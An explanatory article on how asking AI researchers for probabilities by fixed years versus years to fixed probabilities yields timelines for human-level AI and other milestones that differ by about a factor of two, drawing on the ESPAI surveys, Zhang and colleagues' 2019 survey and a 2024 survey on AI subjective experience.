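# Fixed-year and fixed-probability questions in surveys of AI timelines

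## What are the two ways of asking when human-level AI will arrive?

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ask when human-level AI will arrive in two ways. Some respondents get a fixed-year question, which gives a future date and asks how likely human-level AI is to have arrived by then. Others get a fixed-probability question, which gives a probability and asks how many years will pass before human-level AI is that likely to have arrived. Both questions call for the same forecast, but the answers can differ widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey in which answers to the fixed-year question implied a 50% chance of human-level AI within 34 years, while answers to the fixed-probability question implied the same chance within 17 years.

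Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, knew of 19 expert surveys on AI timelines, the first published in 1972. Most of the evidence on the two questions comes from one series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran with collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The dates that people quote from these surveys, such as 2047 for the 2023 edition, average the answers to both questions, with roughly half of the respondents answering each.

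Grace and her co-authors call the two versions "framings", citing the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed in 1981 that the wording of a choice can affect what people choose. The *fixed-years question* gives a future date, or a number of years, and asks for the probability that the milestone will be reached by then. The *fixed-probabilities question* gives a probability and asks how many years it will be until the milestone is that likely to have been reached. The *framing gap* is the difference between the forecasts from the two questions for the same milestone.

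### What respondents read

The wording has barely changed since 2016. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) first defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore any part of a task where being human is an advantage in itself (for example, sitting on a jury) and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore exist while most people still go to work, because nobody has yet bought the machines. For this question, respondents also assume that science continues without major disruption.

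Then come three blanks, which differ by group:

| | Fixed-years question | Fixed-probabilities question |
|---|---|---|
| Stem | "How likely is it that HLMI exists" | "How many years until you expect" |
| The three blanks | in 10 years, in 20 years, in 40 years | a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing |
| What the respondent writes | three percentages | three numbers of years |

For other milestones, the fixed-years question uses 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 in the first column was included in the HLMI question by mistake in an earlier survey, and that they kept it so that the editions would stay comparable.

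AI Impacts also uses both forms for narrower milestones. Respondents estimate when particular occupations could be automated and when AI could do particular tasks, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee. For these milestones, the fixed-probabilities form labels 10% a "small chance", 50% an "even chance" and 90% a "high chance". The HLMI question gives only the percentages.

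### One curve, read in two directions

To see why the two questions should agree, let $F(t)$ be the probability a person gives to the milestone being reached within the next $t$ years. $F$ is a *cumulative distribution*. It never falls as $t$ increases, because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20.

The fixed-years question asks for the probability that human-level AI will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years, so a respondent reports $F(10)$, $F(20)$ and $F(40)$. The fixed-probabilities question asks for the number of years until that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, so a respondent reports $F^{-1}(0.1)$, $F^{-1}(0.5)$ and $F^{-1}(0.9)$, where $F^{-1}(p)$ is the earliest time at which the curve $F$ reaches $p$. Someone who says "50% within 20 years" has stated that $F(20) = 0.5$. If the curve is rising at that point, then $F^{-1}(0.5) = 20$, so to be consistent the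 same person must answer "20 years" when asked for the 50% date.

The given dates and probabilities will seldom line up as neatly as that, but the answers still constrain one another. The general rule is

$$F(t) \ge p \quad \text{if and only if} \quad F^{-1}(p) \le t.$$

Suppose a person answers the fixed-years question with a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 60% within 40. In answer to the fixed-probability question, their 10% date should be 10 years or less (exactly 10 if their cumulative probability is still rising there). Their 50% date should be after 20 years and no later than 40, and their 90% date should be after 40. A 50% date of 15 years would contradict the 30% chance they gave to the first 20 years.

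The rule also gives a test for whole groups. If everyone is coherent and the two groups hold the same mix of views, the share of the fixed-years group giving HLMI at least a 50% chance within 20 years should match the share of the fixed-probabilities group whose 50% date is 20 years away or sooner. The same goes for every other pairing of a date with a probability. The figures of 34 and 17 years come from a less direct comparison. Most people who answer the fixed-years question never name a 50% date, so ESPAI fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves.

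A person with a coherent view may be able to answer the fixed-years question but not every fixed-probability question. For example, if someone thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of never existing, $F$ levels off at 80% and they have no 90% date to give. They still have a 50% date unless they think HLMI is more likely than not to never exist. Some respondents in 2023 ran into this problem and typed "never" or "infinity" into the box for years.

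### Why the gap comes from the question

AI Impacts assigns respondents to the two forms at random, so that a gap between the groups' answers doesn't simply reflect a difference of opinion. If respondents had chosen their own form, people with short timelines might have favoured one of them. In 2023, Grace and colleagues assigned the forms in equal proportions, and each respondent kept the same form for every question about timing to avoid confusion.

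The survey has used several wordings of the question since its first edition in 2016. AI Impacts says on its page about that edition that it did this to reduce noise from framing biases it could not identify in advance.

Random assignment gives each half the same mixture of optimists and sceptics, professors and students, apart from chance differences. Those differences tend to shrink as groups grow, and 1,714 people gave usable answers on HLMI in 2023, or about 850 per half if the split stayed even. The gap has also appeared in other surveys. Grace (2022) described it as having looked very robust in 2016 and reported it again in the 2022 answers on HLMI. Zhang and colleagues also found it in 2019, in a separately recruited sample.

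Two groups that start out alike can become less comparable if one skips more questions, but few respondents skipped questions in the 2023 survey. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and no such question had a response rate below 90%.

Low response rates are a more common complaint about these surveys. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and they may differ from the other 85%. The results could therefore be a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. This matters much less for the gap between the two framings, because any bias in who responds affects both halves of the sample equally.

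Because each participant answers only one form of the question, the surveys can't show whether any one person's answers to the two forms would contradict each other. Analysts can catch some contradictions within a form. In 2023, 196 participants gave at least one set of answers in which the probability fell as time passed, and Grace and colleagues discarded those sets. Even the 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues matched across the 2016 and 2019 surveys got the same form both times.

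The result is compatible with several explanations. Perhaps nearly everyone would shift their dates somewhat if they got the other form of the question, or perhaps most would give the same dates and a minority would shift by many decades. Some respondents may have a settled view that one of the forms distorts, and others may have had no view until they saw the question. Asking the same person both questions would help distinguish these cases, though a respondent who notices that their answers conflict might just adjust the second to fit the first.

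### HLMI and full automation of labor

The surveys also ask about a milestone that sounds much like HLMI, *full automation of labor* (FAOL). This is the point at which, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Like HLMI, it concerns what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it. The FAOL question has more steps than the HLMI question. Respondents first estimate when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) will be fully automatable, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last, and finally give a forecast for all occupations.

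Respondents gave far later dates for FAOL than for HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 paper, reports an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. This is odd, since machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause. They note that only the HLMI question assumes undisrupted science, that thinking through particular occupations first may change people's expectations, and that some respondents may have had physical work in mind for occupations but not for tasks. This gap is separate from the framing gap, which is between two ways of asking about the same milestone. The survey can distinguish the two gaps because half of those who got the FAOL question answered it in the fixed-years form and half in the fixed-probabilities form, as with HLMI (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert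 Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

### The surveys

Most of the evidence comes from five surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. At first, these venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

- **ESPAI 2016** ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. The paper on it, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, had 352 respondents, 21% of the 1,634 authors whom the team contacted.
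- **Zhang and colleagues' survey** ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, with a corrected version in March 2020 for people whose first copy had lost some questions. It drew 524 responses, of which 296 went into the forecasts, and the team also went back to the 2016 respondents.
- **ESPAI 2022** had 738 respondents, 461 of whom gave usable answers on HLMI.
- **ESPAI 2023** ran from 11 to 24 October 2023. By then AI Impacts was inviting authors from six venues, and 2,778 responded.
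- **ESPAI 2024** took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained once the authors had removed people invited in error, and an even chance of HLMI by 2042.

To keep the ESPAI questionnaire short, AI Impacts puts most questions to only a random subset of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents gave usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. The framing gap for FAOL therefore compares fewer than 400 people per framing. In 2022, 202 people gave usable answers on FAOL, or about 100 per framing.

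Unlike the other surveys, the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues asked its new respondents about "human-level machine intelligence", which requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is easier to meet than ESPAI's definition of HLMI, which covers every task and also requires machines to be cheaper. The fixed-years question used 10, 20 and 50 years for new respondents, while recontacted respondents got the older definition and a 40-year interval. Dates from the 2019 survey are therefore not directly comparable with ESPAI dates. Comparing the fixed-years and fixed-probability answers is more reliable, since both halves of the new sample read the same definition.

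## How large is the gap for human-level AI in each survey?

In every survey of AI researchers that asked both questions between 2016 and 2023, the fixed-years question produced later dates for HLMI than the fixed-probabilities question. Where the figures allow a ratio, the fixed-years date is roughly twice as far away. The surveys report the gap differently. The 2016 figures are two medians, the 2019 figure comes from a regression, and only the 2023 figures are a simple pair of dates. The published summaries for 2022 and 2024 give only the pooled forecast.

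### What each survey found

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a pooled 2016 forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years. The team had noticed the framing gap in pilot studies and then found it in every forecasting question in the survey. For HLMI, a chart in the paper shows a separate average curve for each form of the question, but the reported dates combine the two forms.

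Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, reported that in the 2016 survey, people asked the fixed-probabilities question gave a median of about 40 years until a 50% chance of HLMI. People asked the fixed-years question gave a median probability of about 30% that HLMI would arrive within 40 years.

Both medians come directly from respondents' answers, without curve-fitting, because the fixed-probabilities question includes 50% and the fixed-years question includes 40 years. (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists the intervals as 10, 25 and 50 years, but Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2016 survey, give them as 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI.) If the two groups had held the same views and answered coherently, about half of the fixed-years group would have given HLMI at least a 50% chance within 40 years. The median would then have been about 50%, but it was 30%.

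That is a gap of 20 percentage points at a given date, whereas the 2023 figures give a gap in years at a given probability. Converting one into the other takes an assumption about the shape of the curve. Suppose first that HLMI is equally likely to arrive in every future year, if it hasn't arrived already. A 30% chance within 40 years then means that the probability of still not having HLMI after $t$ years is $0.7^{t/40}$, which falls to a half when

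$$t = 40 \times \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.7} \approx 78.$$

On this assumption, the fixed-years group's 50% date was 78 years away, nearly twice the other group's 40 years. But respondents probably expected the yearly chance to rise. The pooled forecast gives 10% within 9 years and 50% within 45, whereas a constant yearly chance that gives 10% within 9 years doesn't reach 50% until year 59. A curve of the form $F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/s)^k}$, where $k$ above 1 means a rising yearly chance, passes through both pooled points if $k$ is about 1.17. With the same $k$, the fixed-years group's 50% date is about 71 years away. Individual people's curves are usually steeper than the average of many people's, and $k = 2$ would give 56 years. So the 2016 ratio was probably between 1.4 and 1.9, with most of the uncertainty coming from the shape of the curve.

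Zhang and colleagues measured the gap in 2019 by regression. They estimated how the logarithm of the time until each respondent's forecast reached 50% varied with the respondent's background and with features of the survey, including the form of the question. Respondents who got the fixed-probabilities question gave timelines 57% shorter than those who got the fixed-years question. Equivalently, the fixed-years question made timelines about 2.3 times as long, so a forecast of 50 years on that question would correspond to about 21 or 22 years on the fixed-probabilities question.

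The same regressions allow the framing gap to be compared with differences between groups of respondents. The largest such difference in 2016 was geographical. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues again found shorter timelines among people educated in Asia, this time 49% shorter, in a model that contained only background variables. When they added features of the survey to the model, the form of the question was the only significant predictor. By 2023 the geographical difference had narrowed to 11 years, measured between respondents from Asia and everyone else, and the framing gap was 17 years.

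Grace reported the gap for HLMI again for the 2022 survey, but Grace and colleagues compare their 2023 results with that survey's pooled forecast, a 50% chance of HLMI within 37 years. AI Impacts first reported the date as 2059, and small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060.

The 2023 edition shows the gap most clearly of the five. Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years (by 2057) for the fixed-years group and within 17 years (by 2040) for the fixed-probabilities group. The headline date of 2047 is where the average of all the curves reaches 50%, and only the fixed-probabilities group thought HLMI more likely than not to exist by then. The exact size of the gap also depends on how the analyst turns three answers into a forecast. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* examines this choice, among others, for the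 2023 data.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the edition AI Impacts ran in December 2024. The news report in Portfolio gives a pooled 50% date of 2042 for HLMI, 18 years after the survey. It warns that the date depends on how the question is put, but its example compares HLMI with the automation of all occupations (2098), and it gives no figures for the two forms of the HLMI question. The data to compare those two forms should exist, since AI Impacts says it has kept all its framings from one edition to the next.

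| Survey | Respondents | Fixed-years question | Fixed-probabilities question | Pooled 50% date | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 in the whole survey | 30% chance within 40 years (median answer) | 50% chance within 40 years (median answer) | 45 years (2061) | 20 percentage points at 40 years; a ratio of roughly 1.4 to 1.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 289 on HLMI | no separate date | no separate date; timelines 57% shorter | 41 years (2060) | a ratio of about 2.3 |
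| ESPAI 2022 | 461 on HLMI | pooled figure only | pooled figure only | 37 years (2059, later recomputed as 2060) | later dates on fixed years; size not given |
| ESPAI 2023 | 1,714 on HLMI | 34 years (2057) | 17 years (2040) | 24 years (2047) | 17 years; a ratio of 2.0 |
| ESPAI 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | pooled figure only | pooled figure only | 18 years (2042) | not given |

The 2019 row uses an easier definition of HLMI than the others, and the 2016 and 2019 ratios rely on the arithmetic above. The 2016 ratio compares typical answers, while the 2023 ratio compares averaged curves.

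### Has the gap grown or shrunk?

Measured as a ratio, the gap has stayed similar across the surveys, at an estimated 1.4 to 1.9 for 2016, 2.3 for 2019 and 2.0 for 2023. These estimates make it unlikely that the gap has closed, but they are not good evidence of a rise and then a fall, because each comes from a different kind of calculation and the 2016 one is a rough conversion. Respondents in 2023 had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many must have thought about AI timelines more than respondents had in 2016, yet their answers still differed by a factor of two depending on which type of question they got.

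The gap in years has probably shrunk because the forecast dates have come closer. If one date is twice as far away as the other, the gap is 40 years when the nearer date is 40 years away, but only 17 when it is 17 years away. The conversion for 2016 gives a gap of 16 to 38 years, or 31 if the curve has the same shape as the pooled forecast. The 2023 gap of 17 years is near the bottom of that range.

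For the editions without separate figures, the pooled forecasts allow a rough estimate of the gap if the ratio between the two question forms stayed constant. In 2023 the pooled forecast of 24 years was almost exactly the geometric mean of the 17 years from fixed probabilities and the 34 from fixed years ($\sqrt{17 \times 34} \approx 24$). If that pattern and the ratio of two also held in 2022, the pooled 37 years would split into about 26 years on fixed probabilities and 52 on fixed years. For 2024 the same calculation splits 18 years into about 13 and 25. The gap would then have shrunk from 26 years in 2022 to 17 in 2023 and about 13 in 2024, without respondents becoming any less sensitive to the question form. These estimates could easily be wrong, since a single edition is weak support for the geometric-mean pattern.

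If the fixed-years question added 17 years to everyone's forecast, it would greatly change the answers about milestones a few years away and hardly affect those about milestones a century away. With a constant ratio of two, the gap would instead grow in proportion to the forecast, so a milestone 4 years away on one form would be 8 years away on the other.

### Which changes between editions survive the gap?

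The pooled HLMI date fell by 13 years, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, although the surveys were only fourteen months apart. That change is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two question types in 2023, so one could doubt that it means anything. Grace and colleagues respond with a comparison that is deliberately unfavourable to finding a change. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, is shorter than the 2022 forecast of 37 years, which pools both question types.

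Three years is not much of a margin, and one of them is just the passing of time between the surveys. But the comparison understates the change, because the pooled forecast constrains the forecasts that went into it. Let $Y(t)$ be the average curve of the fixed-years group, $Q(t)$ the average curve of the fixed-probabilities group, and $w$ the share of respondents in the fixed-years group. The pooled forecast is

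$$P(t) = w\,Y(t) + (1-w)\,Q(t).$$

The pooled 50% date must fall between the two groups' dates, because the average can't reach 50% while both groups are below it or stay under 50% once both are above it. In 2022 the fixed-years question again gave the later dates, so that group's 50% date must have been at least as far away as the pooled date, which was 37 years. In 2023 the fixed-years group's date was 34 years away, at least three years sooner, counting from the time of each survey. If the 2022 date was nearer 52 years, as the constant ratio would suggest, the drop was about 18 years.

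The same reasoning doesn't work for the fixed-probabilities group. It shows only that their date in 2022 was no more than 37 years away, so it could have been 17 years away. Other evidence suggests that this group's forecasts changed too. For the automation of all occupations, Grace and colleagues tested the change from 2022 to 2023 among fixed-probabilities respondents alone and found it significant (p = 0.0052).

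The pooled date could also have changed without any change in opinion if the balance between the forms or the mix of respondents had changed. If a larger share of people had answered the fixed-years question in 2022 than in 2023, the 2022 date would come out later. But AI Impacts assigns the forms at random, with equal odds of getting either. Among 461 people, each form would usually go to between 45% and 55% of them, and that imbalance is far too small to account for 13 years. AI Impacts also invited people from a wider set of venues in 2023, but Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two venues of the earlier editions, with the full sample and found very similar opinions where they checked.

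Over the longer period from 2016 to 2023, forecasts of HLMI moved earlier on both questions. On the fixed-probabilities question, the 50% date went from about 40 years away to 17. On the fixed-years question, the typical respondent in 2016 gave HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years, while the average forecast in 2023 reached 50% within 34 years. The 2016 numbers are medians of raw answers and the 2023 numbers come from averaged curves, so the size of each change is approximate, but I think the difference in method is very unlikely to have changed the direction of either.

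The pooled date barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, moving from 2061 to 2060. Changes in the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers could have cancelled out, but checking this would require separate figures for 2022. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the 2016 forecast by their own method and got 2058, which was not significantly different from the 2060 in their 2019 survey. Their easier definition of HLMI should have made the 2019 date earlier, so under the same definition, opinion may have shifted slightly later.

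The 49 respondents Zhang and colleagues recontacted allow a cleaner comparison, because each person answered the same form under the same definition both times. This group's date moved from 2062 to 2076. The framing gap cannot have caused that shift, but the group was too small to distinguish it from chance.

Comparisons with surveys from before 2016 are less reliable. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the recent surveys of HLMI timelines before it had used the fixed-probabilities question, while its headline date also averaged in the fixed-years answers. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing the surveys they knew of, observe that forecasts have moved further into the future since 2016, with most falling between 2040 and 2070. Adding the fixed-years question may explain some of that apparent shift. The stricter definition of HLMI probably also contributed, since the fixed-probabilities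 answers from 2016 alone still put the 50% date at around 2056.

The drop from 2047 to 2042 in the latest edition is harder to judge. It is less than a third of the 2023 framing gap, and the new pooled date falls between the two dates from the year before (2040 and 2057), so the bounding argument that worked for 2022 and 2023 can't be used here. Both groups may have moved earlier, or the fixed-years group may have moved much earlier while the other stayed at 2040. To pass the test that the 2023 results passed, the fixed-years date for 2024 would have to be earlier than 2047, or less than 23 years away. If it were still twice as far away as the other group's date, it would be about 25 years away and would narrowly fail the test, even though both groups would have moved earlier than in 2023.

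## Does the gap appear for other milestones and other respondents?

In the ESPAI, the framing gap appears for most narrow tasks, for occupations and for FAOL as well as for HLMI, and it is usually wider at high probabilities than at 50%. There is less evidence about people who are not AI researchers. One survey asked researchers and the American public both types of question about when AI might have subjective experience. The usual gap appeared only for the distant future, and in the near term it was reversed.

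### Narrow tasks

In 2016 respondents estimated when 32 tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could, in less than a year, build a system to do the task if it chose to. The tasks ranged from folding laundry to proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and each respondent got four at random. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers to the fixed-year and fixed-probability questions for every task, so readers can compare them without fitting curves.

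One task was to write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. The fixed-probabilities group gave this a 50% chance within 7 years and a 90% chance within 15. The fixed-years group gave it a 25% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Both the 50% date and the 90% date are about three times as far away on the fixed-years question.

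Across the 32 tasks, the fixed-years question gave a later 50% date for 23, the same date for 6 and an earlier date for 3. For four of the 23, the fixed-years median was already above 50% at 10 years, the nearest date in the question. These four count as later because the fixed-probabilities group reached 90% sooner. If the form of the question made no difference, the chance of a split as lopsided as 23 to 3 would be less than 1 in 10,000. This calculation overstates the evidence somewhat because each person answered four tasks in the same form, so the tasks are not independent.

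The gap is clearest for tasks that respondents expected AI to do soon. For nine tasks, including providing phone banking as well as a human operator and winning the World Series of Poker, the fixed-probabilities group's median date for a 90% chance was 10 years away or sooner. If the question format made no difference, the fixed-years group would have given these tasks at least a 90% chance within 10 years. Its median answers ranged from 40% to 90%, and the middle one was 50%.

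Estimating the gap for every task requires drawing lines between the medians. With straight lines, the typical task's 50% date was 1.4 to 2 times as far away on the fixed-years question as on the fixed-probabilities question, which is close to the ratios for HLMI. The estimate is a range because some tasks' dates fell outside the 10 to 50 years in the question. The typical 90% date was 2.5 to 3 times as far away. This second ratio is less reliable because many of the fixed-years dates fall in the long interval between 20 and 50 years, where the true curve may rise faster at first than a straight line.

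Most of the exceptions at the 50% mark disappear at 90%, where five of the six ties and two of the three reversals become gaps in the usual direction. For example, the fixed-years group gave a 57.5% chance that a machine would be able to assemble any LEGO set within 10 years, against 50% from the fixed-probabilities group. But the fixed-probabilities group reached 90% after 15 years, while the fixed-years group was still at 85% after 20.

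Only two tasks show no sign of the usual gap at any point where the answers can be compared. One is transcribing accented speech in a noisy room, for which the fixed-years group gave a 65% chance within 10 years and 95% within 20, compared with 50% and 90% from the fixed-probability group. The other is translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document.

Small samples and round-number answers could explain exceptions like these. With 352 respondents and four tasks each, at most about 44 people saw the average task, or 22 per form. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so medians tie easily. In all nine exceptions at the 50% mark, the fixed-probabilities median was exactly 10 or 20 years, both of which appear in the fixed-years question. But the exceptions do qualify the claim in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that the gap appeared in every forecasting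 question. It appeared in nearly all of them, and more reliably for high probabilities than for even odds.

The 2023 survey could give a better measurement, since it collected around 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks. Grace and colleagues report that the effect appeared again, but the example they give is HLMI.

### Occupations and full automation of labor

The occupation questions give the same picture. These are the median answers from 2016:

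| Milestone | Fixed-probabilities question: years until 10%, 50%, 90% | Fixed-years question: chance within 10, 20, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5, 13.5, 20 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| AI researcher | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| An occupation the respondent expects to be among the last | 50, 100, 200 | 0%, 0%, 3.5% |
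| FAOL | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% |

AI Impacts says that the fixed-years question "universally" gives later dates for these milestones. Truck driving is a partial exception, because both groups gave it a 50% chance within 10 years. For 20 years, one group gave it a 90% chance and the other 75%.

The gap looks much larger in probability than in years. The date by which machines have a 10% chance of being able to do AI research is 25 years away on one question and 50 on the other, a ratio of two. But one group gave a 50% chance of this happening within 50 years, while the other gave it a 10% chance.

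For FAOL, the fixed-probabilities group put the 10% date 50 years away, but the fixed-years group gave only a 3% chance by then. The groups were closer at this low probability in 2023, when the median fixed-probabilities answer put the 10% date 40 years away and the median fixed-years answer gave a 10% chance within 50 years.

The difference between HLMI and FAOL appears on both forms of the question. In 2016 the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and of FAOL within 90 years. The fixed-years group gave HLMI a 10% chance and FAOL a 0.01% chance within 20 years. Comparing an HLMI date from one form with an FAOL date from the other therefore mixes the effect of the milestone with the effect of the question form.

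### One occupation worked through

AI Impacts published percentiles as well as medians for the retail salesperson question in the 2023 survey, so the gap can be checked directly. The median answer to the fixed-years question was a 50% chance by 2043, 20 years after the survey. Among people who got the fixed-probabilities question, 2043 was the 85th percentile answer for the year when the chance reaches 50%, so at least 85% of them named that year or an earlier one.

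If the two groups held the same coherent views, at least 85% of the fixed-years group should have given a chance of 50% or more by 2043. The actual share is at least 50%, because the median answer was 50%, and could be higher if many people wrote exactly 50%. It can't exceed 75%, because the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 90%, which means a quarter of the group gave 30% or less. The gap is therefore at least 10 percentage points and may be 35 or more. If the groups were as large as those that answered the FAOL question at the end of this sequence, the standard error would be about 3 points, so even a 10-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

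The two groups' answers were no closer for 2073. The median answer in the fixed-years group was a 90% chance by then, and more than a quarter of the group wrote 100%. But in the fixed-probabilities group, at least 85% of respondents gave a date well before 2073 for a 90% chance.

Opinions within each group also varied widely. For 2043, the middle 70% of the fixed-years answers ran from 10% to 98%. The form of the question shifts the whole spread of answers, but it would still be a poor predictor of any one person's answer.

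### People who are not AI researchers

Before the 2016 survey, AI Impacts tried its questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. AI Impacts reported in one sentence, with no sample sizes or medians, that these workers also gave later forecasts on the fixed-years question for most of the milestones. The pilots are therefore some evidence that the gap isn't limited to experts, but they can't show whether experts are less prone to it.

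The only detailed comparison concerns a different milestone. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked when an AI system would exist that has "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. They surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. The AI researchers had published in the same six venues that AI Impacts drew on for ESPAI 2023. They recruited the adults through Prolific, an online survey platform, to match the population on sex, age, ethnicity and politics.

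Each group was split about evenly between the two forms. The fixed-years question named three calendar years, 2024, 2034 and 2100, and the first of these asked whether such a system already existed. The fixed-probabilities question used the usual 10%, 50% and 90% but asked for calendar years. After removing incoherent answers, Dreksler and colleagues got these medians:

| Group | Fixed-years question: chance by 2024, 2034, 2100 | Fixed-probabilities question: year of 10%, 50%, 90% |
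|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1%, 25%, 70% (265 people) | 2030, 2050, 2100 (244 people) |
| US public | 5%, 30%, 60% (368 people) | 2030, 2050, 2075 (362 people) |

For the distant future, the gap runs in the usual direction among both researchers and the public. In each sample, at least half of the fixed-probabilities group put the 90% date at 2100 or earlier, but fewer than half of the fixed-years group gave a 90% chance by 2100. The gap also appears at a 50% chance. About three-quarters of each fixed-probabilities group expected at least a 50% chance by 2100, while the median fixed-years answers were 70% and 60%, and a quarter of each fixed-years group gave 30% or less.

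The gap is reversed for 2024. At least a quarter of the researchers on the fixed-years question gave a 10% chance or more that AI with subjective experience already existed that year. On the fixed-probabilities question, three-quarters of the researchers put the 10% date at 2027 or later. The public's answers are again similar. The fixed-years question therefore produced earlier forecasts for the near term and later ones for the end of the century.

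To put both forms on one scale, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers. The table shows the average probability that these curves give for each year:

| Year | Researchers, fixed years | Researchers, fixed probabilities | Public, fixed years | Public, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 4% | 22% | 5% |
| 2030 | 30% | 15% | 34% | 18% |
| 2034 | 36% | 26% | 39% | 30% |
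| 2050 | about 49% | about 52% | 51% | 54% |

The researchers' figures for 2050 are calculated from the public's figures and the combined figures for both groups. For 2060, the combined averages were 55% on the fixed-year question and 61% on the fixed-probability question. Dreksler and colleagues compared the 50% dates from the two forms of the question and found no significant difference (p = 0.88).

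That result is weaker than it looks. The fixed-years question named no date between 2034 and 2100, so the point where a person's curve crosses 50% often depends on how the analyst fills in those 66 years. A straight line through the median answers reaches 50% in about 2071 for the researchers and about 2078 for the public, both more than 20 years later than the fixed-probabilities median of 2050. The fitted curves rise faster than a straight line just after 2034 and then flatten. Respondents may well have had that shape in mind, but none of them stated it. The reversal in the near term and the usual gap in 2100 are safer findings, because they come directly from the answers.

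Dreksler and colleagues caution that respondents couldn't answer "never" on the fixed-probabilities question, which may have made forecasts at the far end earlier and less reliable. On a separate question that everyone saw, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, and the median researcher gave 10%. Someone who gives "never" a 25% chance can't consistently name a date by which the chance reaches 90%, yet the public's median 90% date was 2075. The fixed-years answers fit better with the separate question, since a 60% chance by 2100 leaves room for a 25% chance of "never".

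### Do experts show the gap less?

The survey gives little reason to think that the gap differs between researchers and the public. In the fitted averages for 2030, the fixed-years question gave a higher probability than the fixed-probabilities question, by 15 points for researchers and 16 for the public. For 2034 the differences were 10 and 9 points. The gap looks wider for the public at later dates. The public's median answers were 90% by 2075 on the fixed-probabilities question and 60% by 2100 on the fixed-years question, while researchers' were 90% by 2100 and 70% by 2100. But the fixed-probabilities question had no "never" option, which would have distorted the public's answers more because the public gave "never" a higher probability than researchers did. The test comparing the two questions pooled researchers and the public, so it doesn't show whether the groups responded differently.

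ESPAI 2023 and the 2024 survey recruited researchers from the same venues about seven months apart, so their answers can be compared. In ESPAI 2023, researchers' forecasts of the time until HLMI differed by a factor of two between the two forms of the question. For subjective experience, a gap of that size at the 50% mark would mean a fixed-years date of about 2076 if the fixed-probabilities date was 2050. The fitted curves are nowhere near that, although the straight-line reading of the medians is fairly close. In the near term, researchers clearly gave earlier forecasts on the fixed-years question than on the fixed-probabilities question. So the same kind of respondent can show the gap in either direction, depending on what the question asks.

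Several things changed at once, and the survey can't separate their effects. The milestone was more contested, and some respondents thought it might already have happened. The dates also differed. ESPAI's fixed-years question on HLMI used points 10, 20 and 40 years away, while this one used the current year and points 10 and 76 years away.

The survey also allows a small comparison at exactly 50%, without fitting a curve. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to guess the typical AI researcher's answer to the middle item of their own form. Researchers on the fixed-years question guessed that their colleagues would give a 50% chance by 2034, while those on the fixed-probabilities question guessed a 50% date of about 2050. Members of the public who made the same guesses about AI researchers showed almost no gap, with 50% by 2034 on one form and a 50% date of 2035 on the other. These are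 guesses about other people's opinions, and some respondents may have written 50% because they had no idea.

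## How much of the gap depends on how the answers are analysed?

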